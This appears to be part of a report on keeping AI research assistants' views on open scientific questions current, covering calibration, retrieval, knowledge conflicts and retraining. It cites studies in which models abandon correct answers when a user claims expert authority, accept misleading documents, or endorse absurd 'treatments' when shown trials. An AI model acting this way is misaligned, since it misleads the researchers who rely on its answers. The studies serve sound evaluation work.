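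Igoe and colleagues showed the models one result at a time and recorded the probability after each. They then grouped the updates by size and, among those that started from similar probabilities, compared how often the hypothesis was true after a large update and after almost none. If the updates are the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times as high after an update of 10 decibans as after almost none. β is the slope of the relationship between update size and the log odds that the hypothesis is true. A β of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a β above 1 means they are too small. A β below 1 means they are too large, and multiplying each update by β would correct them on average.

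Every model had a β below 1, ranging from 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning to 0.89 for Ibis0, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in between. A model with a β of 0.13 that went from 50% to 91% should on average have gone only to 57%. Part of this overreaction is noise, because a model that writes its answer as text gives slightly different numbers each time, and this random variation lowers β. But the version of Ibis0 that outputs a number directly has no such randomness, and its β was still only 0.41. This version also had the best Brier score, so a model can make good forecasts overall and still misjudge single results.

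The direction of the updates was more reliable. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a contrary one and moved little after an inconclusive one. But the total movement was small. After 16 results, Opus 5 had moved towards the right answer by an average of 1.39 decibans, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%.

Opus 5 also gave a lot of weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across the genome, which biologists had ranked below direct measurements of the gene in question. On the genetic data, all the models gave more weight to a variant's effects on other traits than the biologists' ranking supports. The ranking could be wrong, but if the models are wrong, checking one against another won't reveal the mistake, because they all depart from the ranking in the same way.

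Two further tests checked consistency. In the first, the researchers put one strong piece of evidence in different places in a list of ten and measured how much more it counted when it came first. In the second, they showed a supporting result, an equally strong contrary one, and then both together. The combined weight should equal the sum of the two separate weights, and the researchers measured how far it differed from that sum.

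| Model | Brier score | AUROC | β | Extra weight when first | Gap for a conflicting pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.03 dB | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.27 dB | 1.55 dB |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.13 | +0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.89 | +0.18 dB | 0.94 dB |
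| Ibis0, direct number | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.41 | +1.01 dB | 4.16 dB |

The order of the evidence hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, and it combined conflicting results almost perfectly. The untrained Qwen3 was off by 7.54 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. A maintainer who uses a small model should therefore give it the same evidence in several orders and average the answers. With a stronger model, the extra runs may not be worthwhile.

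These tests are simpler than real research. Each piece of evidence is a short, structured summary, and each hypothesis is either supported or not. The model doesn't have to detect that researchers lost track of half the patients in a trial, or that two papers used the same data.

### Following a question for months

An assistant that maintained its own range would also have to decide when to revise it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with news instead of science. It replayed late December 2025 to the end of March 2026, one day at a time, for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as search. The agents had 330 questions, including who would become Nepal's next prime minister, and an archive of over seven million articles, with more added every day. For each question, they could list up to five possible answers with probabilities, and change the list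 whenever they liked.

The best agent, GPT 5.5, gave the highest probability to the right answer on 25% of the questions. The researchers had removed questions that a model could answer from older news, so this figure is more useful for comparing the agents than for judging how well they forecast in general. GPT 5.5 was often overconfident, giving 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 0.5. Several open models did worse on the study's version of the Brier score than an agent that gave no answers.

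Some models hardly revised their answers. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents submitted answers on the first day and then just advanced the calendar, until the researchers added instructions encouraging updates. Even in the final runs, GLM 5.1 made few revisions. Agents also wrote down reasons or lessons in their notes, later treated them as established facts, and made overconfident forecasts based on them.

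Goel and colleagues ran three variations that show how strongly an earlier answer can hold a model back. In the first, every agent started from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. None improved on them enough to score better than giving no answers, even though the agents were shown their poor scores as questions were settled. In the second, GPT 5.5 answered each question afresh the day before it was settled, with no earlier forecast to revise. It got 31.2% right, compared with 24.8% when it had updated its answers over the three months. Being able to concentrate on one question at a time may explain some of the difference, and its probabilities were no better calibrated. In the third, no news arrived after the first day, but GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and became more confident in them, until its score fell below that of giving no answers.

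A model that keeps rereading the literature on a scientific question could become too certain in the same way, especially if it reads its own earlier summaries. Deleting the notes isn't a good solution, because all three models that the researchers tested without a memory did worse. Keeping the findings and their sources but leaving out the earlier verdict would probably work better. The model can then judge the question afresh, and the maintainer can compare its answer with the old one.

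All the agents in the study now have newer versions. News questions are usually settled within weeks, but scientific questions rarely are, so a model would have even less chance to learn from its mistakes in science.

### What else the model has been reading

Text that has little bearing on a question can change a model's answer to it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again in the same conversation. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 had changed its view on 27.2% of political survey questions. When the models searched the web and wrote a report instead, the figures were lower, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. The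 researchers think views changed less often here because the search tools kept only short excerpts and summaries.

A good argument should have some effect on a model, so a change of view after reading isn't a fault in itself. But when Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question, the shifts mostly persisted. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its view 83% to 90% of the time on the questions chosen for this test. A text's overall slant seems to have mattered more than what it said about the subject of the question. This part of the study used only ten questions and six texts, and the software that picked out related sentences may have missed some. None of the questions was scientific, and the models date from 2025.

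The result still suggests that an assistant shouldn't revise the range of positions in a conversation where it has just spent an hour helping a researcher defend one theory. A maintainer can measure the effect by asking for the range before and after such a session, and also asking twice with nothing in between to see how much the answers change by chance.

Earlier text can also improve a model's judgment, if it is relevant. The AutoDiscovery system proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code, and looks for surprises. It measures surprise by how much a test changes a language model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noticed that the system asks for the estimate before the test without mentioning its earlier findings. For example, after finding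 that larger lakes contain more species of fish, it may test whether the largest lakes contain the most and count the result as a second discovery.

When the researchers gave the model (GPT-5-mini) the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its estimate, its estimates came closer to the test results. The average number of surprises per run of 200 hypotheses fell by about 37%, from 85 to about 53. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings already bore on 13 of 44 original surprises in one field and 8 of 32 in the other.

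The earlier findings removed just over half of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because they sometimes pushed the model's estimate away from the test result. Selecting the relevant findings worked slightly better than supplying all of them. In longer runs, supplying all of them left more surprises and took over eight times as much text. For a range of positions, this favours giving the model a short list of the most relevant studies, chosen separately for each question.

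### Corrections and withdrawals

Users often tell an assistant that it is wrong, and sometimes they are right. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured how well models tell the difference. A model first answered a multiple-choice question. If it was right, a user then suggested a wrong option, and if it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. The study defines a model's selectivity as

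S = U − F,

where U is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a right suggestion, and F is the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. A model that always gives in has a selectivity of zero, and so does one that never does.

GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of the right suggestions and 8.3% of the wrong ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 71.6 points. Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, accepted only 35.8% of the right suggestions and abandoned 49.9% of its right answers, for a selectivity of −14.1 points, so a user who tried to correct it would on balance have made its answers worse. It was especially sensitive to status, abandoning right answers 36.5 points more often when the user said that an expert or a textbook disagreed than when the user merely expressed doubt. SmolLM3-3B, another small model, adopted every suggestion, right or wrong.

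The user in these tests never gave a reason, so a model could tell a good suggestion from a bad one only by what it had learned in training. If a user says that a trial published after the training data ended has overturned a position, even a model as selective as GPT-4o has nothing to check the claim against. The assistant should look for the trial before it changes its answer. GPT-4o and the other models in the study are also old by now.

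Withdrawn evidence causes a different problem, because when a journal retracts one of several studies that support a position, the others may still be enough to support it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models account for this. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so B is the answer. When the user then withdraws B's priority, B is still the answer because it has the highest score.

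Ten open models all solved the original task. After a reason for the conclusion was withdrawn, they gave the right answer 93.1% of the time when it had changed but only 46.7% of the time when it had stayed the same. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason. The models followed the same pattern on two sets of logic problems, but on a fourth task, which involved tracking changing situations, they did slightly better when the answer stayed the same.

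When the models could write a brief explanation before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. Instructing them to check the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about three points on average across the four tasks. As in biology, training on a task helped a lot with that task and only modestly with others. The models were all small or medium-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may do much better on problems this simple.

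If a journal retracted one of the trials behind the view that antibiotics slightly lower the risk of another urinary infection, a model that made this mistake would drop the position, even if the remaining trials still supported it. Recalculating the weights without the retracted trial avoids the mistake.

### Asking several models

It is tempting to deal with one model's errors by asking several and going with the majority. Nee and colleagues show why this helps less than it seems. Across the seven commercial and open models whose published answers they reanalysed, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.285. The formula for correlated papers applies here too, and gives

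7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58.

The seven models therefore counted for about as much as two and a half independent ones. The most common answer was right on 88.6% of the questions, compared with 95.3% for the best single model, because weaker models could outvote the best one. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions raised the combined answer's accuracy to 96.2%.

At least one of the seven models was right on 99.8% of the questions. So when one model disagrees with the rest, it is worth finding out why instead of outvoting it.

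The models should also answer separately. In one of Goel and colleagues' experiments, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see the average of their forecasts. They were told they would score better for being right where the others were wrong, but their forecasts still moved closer together, while those of copies that worked alone moved further apart.

### Which parts to leave to the model

Two of these studies found that a model's judgments became more useful when a separate program did the calculations. Igoe and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Ibis0 which experiment would be most informative about a hypothesis. The experiments they chose reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits on average. (One bit would settle a question that starts at 50%.) When a program used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate the expected benefit of each experiment, the reduction was 0.155 bits. The comparison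 somewhat favours the program, because Ibis0 also measured the reduction.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that rewarding AutoDiscovery according to the better-informed estimates didn't help it find more real surprises. It found 31% more after they added two fixed rules for choosing what to test. One rule skipped hypotheses if earlier findings had already changed the model's estimate of them, and the other favoured hypotheses unlike any the system had tested before.

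A model can probably find new studies, identify which position each one supports, and draft the reasons without much help, if somebody spot-checks the results. It shouldn't set the size of the update by itself. The maintainer can ask the model for the update size in a new conversation, one study at a time, without showing it the current weights. A program then multiplies the answer by the model's β for that field and applies the α rule.

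Suppose the model estimates that a result is ten times as probable under position B as under position A, which is 10 decibans, and its β in the field is 0.4. The corrected weight is 4 decibans, or a factor of 2.5. If A had twice B's weight before the study, the model's own estimate would put B ahead by five to one, and the corrected figure would put B ahead by only five to four. Multiplying the decibans by β is the same as raising the likelihoods to a power t, so the maintainer can use the measured β as a starting point for t and lower it further if the study itself is weak.

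A person still has to decide whether the study is sound, whether it used new data, and whether the list of positions is incomplete. A person should also approve every removal, because models overreact to single results and can drop a conclusion that still has support. Both errors would remove positions too early.

Measuring β requires dozens of past findings, and preferably hundreds, on questions that research has since settled. The questions should have been settled after the model's training cutoff, or the model may remember the answers. Igoe and colleagues have published their data and code, so a group in cancer biology can test each new model. Medicine could assemble a similar dataset from trials and later reviews. Alignment research has few settled questions, so maintainers in that field will have to choose the size of each update themselves for now.

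## Supplying new literature when a question is asked

Retrieval is the fastest way to get a new finding into an assistant's answers, because it requires no retraining. But a retrieved paper affects answers only while it stays in the model's input. The next person who asks about antibiotics after a urinary infection gets the old range of positions, unless the assistant repeats the search or somebody has stored what it found.

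The search also has to work each time, and often it doesn't help much. Search tools changed models' accuracy on Guan and colleagues' guideline questions by between −3.15% and +14.14%. The assistant has to decide to search, word a query, get useful results, read the right ones, weigh them against what it learned in training, and write the answer. A mistake at any of these steps can leave an outdated range in the answer.

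### Deciding to search and wording the query

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of them, Grok-4.3 on 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584 and GPT-5.3-chat on 140. The developer's instructions explain part of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini normally searched on 634 prompts, but on 478 when the researchers gave it the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat.

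Searching didn't always improve the answers. The researchers took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and repeated them with search turned off. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average rating for factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29.

A model is more likely to search when a question contains a time cue such as "latest" or "this week". Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked small commercial models from 2025 about news that had appeared after their training. The score was roughly the share of questions on which a model searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it should have searched and didn't. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. "Do long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children?"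 has no time cue and sounds like a textbook question, so a model may well answer it without searching. It seems safer to have the software run a search for every question about an open scientific issue than to leave the choice to the model.

That policy may make an assistant less likely to say that the evidence is too weak to support an answer, which is the correct position on some scientific questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining to answer the ones that don't.

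The wording of a query can also keep an assistant's range of positions out of date. In 2023, liver specialists renamed non-alcoholic fatty liver disease "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", and a search for the old name will tend to favour papers from before the change. Amani and colleagues found that the terms in an assistant's first query came mostly from the user's message and the earlier conversation, so a user who writes in old terms will probably get a search in old terms. Later queries included more terms from earlier results, so an assistant that searches more than once may pick up the new name.

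A wrong answer suggested at the start can do more damage than an old name. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), models searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so they couldn't rely on memory. In one test, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. In another, the first page of results always held a misleading document, a correct one and a neutral one, and the researchers swapped the order of the first two. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the model did slightly better.

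| Model | Extra wrong answers when the misleading document came first | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Drop in how often it found contrary evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 0.5 |

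After the user made a wrong suggestion in this test, the two GPT models mostly failed to find the evidence against it. Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 found that evidence as often as before but still did worse, so their mistakes came after finding it. An outdated position in a model's own weights might steer its searches the same way, but that is a guess.

### Ranking and reading

Search tools built for language models return short lists. Amani and colleagues counted about five to fourteen results per query on four chatbot platforms. Ten websites supplied 21.3% of all results on ChatGPT and 32.3% on Grok, with Reddit and YouTube prominent on both. Such a list leaves little room for a minority position that only specialists discuss.

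*MetaSyn* (2026) points out that ranking by topic also can't enforce a review's rules about patients, study design, comparison treatment or outcome. A search about antibiotics and urinary infections will return trials of prevention in children, but also trials in adults and trials of how long to treat an infection. Ranking by date or filtering out retracted papers won't remove a recent trial that answers a different question.

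The order of the results mattered much less when Xiao and Yu gave the models every document in full at the start, and they detected an effect in only one of ten models. The two versions of the experiment also differed in other ways, so the full documents may not explain all of the change, but the result is a reason to put whole papers into the input instead of letting the model choose from short extracts. This would probably be enough for some models. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer if it had opened the correct document, but it opened that document in only 58 of 200 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those.

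Even a model given the right document may leave part of the update out of its answer. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. For each change, the models received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but included all of it in only 77.9%. For the small Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%.

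Two clinicians reviewed 144 incomplete answers from Qwen3-4B and judged only 61 of them clinically incorrect. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when the guideline had added a new one. The higher rate is a problem for keeping a range of positions current, because many changes to a reasonable range are changes in strength or certainty, like Cochrane's move from "appear to reduce" to "may reduce".

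Zeng and colleagues also tried telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and slightly more answers were clinically correct. The share of answers that included the whole change rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

### When a document contradicts the model

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between what a model learned in training and the content of a document in its input. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one. In many of the documents, the researchers had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly.

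When GPT-4o had been right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus switched least often, at 31.3%. When the model had been wrong and the document was right, both switched about 90% of the time. Models were less likely to accept an altered answer in a document if it was far from the truth, or if they had been confident in their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o first answered 20 milligrams. It accepted the correct figure of 30 from a document, and also a false figure of 45, but not 300.

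On this evidence, an outdated model should be easy to correct with an accurate new document, but scientific positions may be harder to shift. A 2026 keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that documents were least persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute. These traits indicated resistance more consistently than how well known the fact was.

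Retrieved documents also contradict each other. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which answer they adopted. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone to a passage made little difference to how often models adopted its answer, or even made them adopt it less often. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made them adopt it much more often. The models were GPT-4 and others of its time, and current ones may be better judges. If they aren't, a web page written to match popular questions could influence a model's answer more than a careful review does.

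The most relevant recent test is *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It has 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts, and reviewers sorted the questions into four groups. In the first, the findings are compatible. In the second, they look contradictory, but differences in study conditions, such as cell type, explain why. In the third, the contradiction is real. For example, some studies in rats found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure, while others found that ANP inhibits it. In the fourth, the abstracts don't answer the question.

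The strongest of the eight models generally matched the reviewers' answers more than 90% of the time on the other three groups. On the real contradictions, agreement was only 4.10% to 33.85%, even though the researchers told the models which kind of conflict they faced and how to handle it. In 69.16% of the failures, the model didn't commit to a main conclusion.

For an assistant that is supposed to present a range, declining to pick a winner isn't a fault in itself, and this benchmark counts it as one. Its reviewers had kept only questions on which one conclusion was clearly better supported, however, for example by a randomised trial against preliminary work. A model that lists both sides without mentioning the difference creates the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warned about. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is worse for a range. When the models had to identify the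 type of conflict themselves, they put 34.9% of the real contradictions down to differences in study conditions. An assistant that does this will tell the user that a live dispute has been explained away. (GPT-6.1 Terra ran with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with very little, so both might do better in normal use.)

Software can detect when documents disagree. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), Han, Lan and Kilicoglu combined a model's confidence with a separate conflict detector to decide which health questions the model should decline. The questions came from *HealthContradict* (2025), which pairs each one with two contradictory documents. When a wrong document came before a correct one, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 3.6 to 14.4 points higher than with confidence alone. An AI research assistant could use the same signal to present both positions instead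 of declining.

### Writing the answer

A model can correctly judge that a question is unstudied and still not say so plainly in its answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them yet. The search tool couldn't return those papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers to the same questions, it said this plainly only 8% of the time. Usually it acknowledged that the question was open and then described earlier work as having covered most of it.

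Part of the cause is what the model learned in training. Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper in the input with one that only shared the topic. This reduced hedging by 47 points when the removed paper was new to the model, but by only 14 points when the model had learned it in training. An old paper can therefore still affect the answer after it is removed from the search results.

Amani and colleagues found something similar in real conversations. They split assistants' answers into single claims and checked each one against every page the search had returned. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in those pages and probably came from the model's weights. These claims were also the least accurate, with an average rating of 2.84 on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. An answer with recent citations can therefore still include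 positions from an old range.

Zyskind's remedy was to use a fixed template for the key sentences instead of having the model write them. The template gives the model's own yes-or-no judgment, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, according to a separate check of that paper. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Asking models to begin with their judgment helped much less, because they then made it less clear. For a range of positions, a template could fill in the name, status and date of each position, and the model could write only the explanation.

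### One new paper against an established position

New evidence can have too much effect as well as too little. An assistant that searches for recent work may find a single preprint, read nothing else, and present its result as the current view. Models already overreact to single results when they estimate probabilities, as their β values below 1 show, and a search that returns one striking paper makes this worse.

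Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models follow the studies they are given. They took 203 questions about treatments, each with the trials that answer it, and replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 mostly reported that the "treatment" worked as well as the original had, even if it was a SIM card or heroin. Without the trials, the models were often uncertain. Telling them to be sceptical made them choose "uncertain" more often, but still not often enough for the objects and poisons.

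The result is slightly less alarming than it sounds, because the questions were about what "these studies" showed, and a model that answered literally did what was asked. But users also ask assistants to summarise papers in this way, and they can then mistake the summary for an answer to the general question.

The arithmetic shows how much a single paper should matter. Cochrane's 2011 estimate from the better antibiotic trials was a risk ratio of 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose a preprint now reports a small trial with a ratio of 0.36 and a standard error of 0.5. Its confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.96, so the authors can call the result statistically significant. The usual way to combine the two is to weight each by one over its squared standard error:

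ln r = (34.6 × ln 0.68 + 4 × ln 0.36) / 38.6 = −0.45,

which gives a ratio of 0.64. An assistant that read only the preprint would report that antibiotics cut the risk by 64%. One that added it to the earlier trials would move from 32% to 36%, and "small benefit" would remain the best-supported position.

### Does retrieval broaden or narrow the answer?

In September 2026, ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* reported that even the most diverse chatbot trails a simple web search by nearly 19%. The underlying paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), gave Google's results a diversity score of 3,110 and GPT-5 a score of 2,621.Search therefore scored 18.7% higher than GPT-5, but the news report used that figure for how far GPT-5 trails search, which is 15.7%.

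The researchers put 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics to 27 models, split the answers into claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. If p_i is the share of claims in group i, the diversity is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Two claims that each appear half the time score 2. If one appears 95% of the time and the other 5%, the score is 1.22.

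Retrieval made the answers broader, adding about 657 to the average score of about 940 for models that answered from their weights alone. The gain tended to be larger for countries whose topics returned more diverse search results (a correlation of 0.73). Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones.

These figures support retrieval, with some reservations. Wright and colleagues shuffled the retrieved passages to vary what the models read, which may have increased the gain. They measured variety across many answers, but a researcher usually reads one. Their example topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, included no open scientific questions. A model can also score higher by adding twenty details about one position while leaving out its rival. For a scientific question, checking whether the answer includes each position in the reference range is more useful.

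### Better searches

An assistant can keep a single paper from dominating its answer by retrieving reviews first. It starts with the latest systematic review, notes the date of that review's last literature search, and then looks only for studies that have appeared since. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends systematic reviews as a model for this kind of work. It also recommends that a synthesis separate results that others have reproduced from those that only one laboratory has found. This method is limited because many questions have no recent review, particularly in alignment research.

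A second method is to search for evidence for and against each position. Wan and colleagues built their dataset this way, turning each question into an affirmative statement and a negative one. The two searches returned many of the same pages, so the opposing query needs its own terms, such as the name of the rival theory. Finding contrary evidence also isn't enough. When Xiao and Yu instructed models to look for it or to read both sides, some models opened more of it but became less accurate.

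The assistant can also search for the name of each important finding together with "replication", "retraction" or "superseded by". This takes a few extra queries and catches changes that an ordinary search may miss. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the 2025 version dropped this advice after the drug's American approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A search for the drug and the disease could easily return the 2024 text, which was good evidence at the time. A search that included "withdrawn" would be more likely to reveal the change. Adding these terms can't help with a finding that simply fell out of favour, because nobody publishes a notice when that happens.

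Dates in the answer help the reader judge the search, though they don't improve it. "Antibiotics may slightly lower the risk" sounds current. "A 2019 review found that antibiotics may slightly lower the risk, and a search today found no newer review" shows how old the evidence is and that the assistant looked for something newer. The software should take these dates from the documents' records, since models are unreliable about dates.

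If a group can adopt only one of these methods, retrieving reviews first is probably the best choice in medicine. In a field with few reviews, searching for each position separately is likely to help more.

### A stored reference range

All of these methods repeat the work for every user, and two people who ask the same question on the same day may get different ranges. The alternative is to do the work once and save the reference range in a file that the assistant can load. When a user's question matches an entry in the file, the software adds that entry to the model's input before the model answers.

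The assistant can still search for work published after the entry's date, so the user can hear about a striking preprint on the day it appears. The assistant reports this work separately, as "new since the last update", and a new paper doesn't change any position's status until the maintainer has applied the α rule to it.

Entries should be short. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the longer the new recommendation was, the less often the model included all of it, and a model that reads stored entries will probably also omit parts of long ones more often. A template for the names and statuses of the positions reduces the risk of omissions.

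Maintaining the entries mainly takes people's time. If a group keeps 200 entries and each needs three hours of work twice a year, that comes to 1,200 hours, or about two thirds of a full-time job. A model can reduce this time by drafting entries. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, researchers used a model to extract the spread of opinion from papers on superconductors. The overall spread hardly changed when they reworded the prompt or switched to another model, but the balance between the explanations shifted when they took citations and research methods into account. Even a repeatable draft can therefore depend on a choice about what to take into account, which somebody has to make and record.

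The file can also become outdated, and then it may do more harm than having no file, because the assistant would present an old range to everyone who asks with the authority of a curated source. Many living reviews stopped being updated without notice, and the same could easily happen to this file. If entries age like the reviews that Shojania and colleagues followed, about 11% will need a change within two years of their last search, or 22 entries out of 200.

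Each entry should have an expiry date, sooner in fast-moving fields. After that date, the software stops treating the entry as current, runs a full search, and tells the user when the range was last checked. Logging every paper that the assistant reports as "new since the last update" also helps. If several users' searches turn up the same paper, the maintainer should first review the entry it concerns.

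A stored range covers only the questions somebody thought to include. Researchers will ask many others, and for those the assistant still depends on a fresh search and on whatever range its weights contain.

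## Changing the model itself: retraining and targeted edits

Changing a model's weights can improve its answers to questions that nobody thought to include in a stored range, and the improvement lasts after the conversation ends. A developer can train a new model from scratch, continue pretraining an existing model on recent text, or edit individual beliefs.

The costs differ greatly. Training takes roughly 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) arithmetic operations. The table applies this rule to a model with 70 billion weights, trained on graphics processors that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $3 an hour. The amounts of text are plausible examples, and the prices cover only the final run, not staff or failed experiments.

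| | New model | Continued pretraining | Edit to one belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 10 trillion tokens | 2 billion tokens (a field's papers and as much older text) | 80 million tokens (80,000 short documents) |
| Processor time | 2.9 million hours | 580 hours | 23 hours |
| Rent | $8.8 million | $1,750 | $70 |
| Delay | Many months | Days to weeks | Days |
| Who can do it | A few companies | Anyone who has the weights | Anyone who has the weights |
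| What else changes | Everything | Older knowledge, and often the model's manner | Related beliefs, and sometimes unrelated behaviour |

### How often new models bring new knowledge

Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, describes two stages that follow months of pretraining. Developers first train the model on a smaller amount of high-quality material in chosen subjects, then turn it into an assistant. They can repeat both stages on the same pretrained model and release the result under a new version number, so a new version may have no newer knowledge than the previous one.

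The table covers Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's main GPT models since mid-2025. The release dates come from the endoflife.date pages on Claude and on OpenAI's models. The cutoffs come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Jozefiak and *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Cutoff moved by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | March 2025 | |
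| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | March 2025 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | August 2025 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | January 2026 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | June 2026 | 1 month |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 30 September 2024 | |
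| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | 2½ months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 2½ months |

Five of the 13 upgrades kept the old cutoff. A paper published on 1 October 2024 missed the cutoff for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so it could not have affected a GPT model's weights until GPT-5.2, more than 14 months later. That minimum delay has since shortened to between 126 and 198 days for a paper published between the cutoffs of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even then, the model may not have learned the paper, because there was still little text about it.

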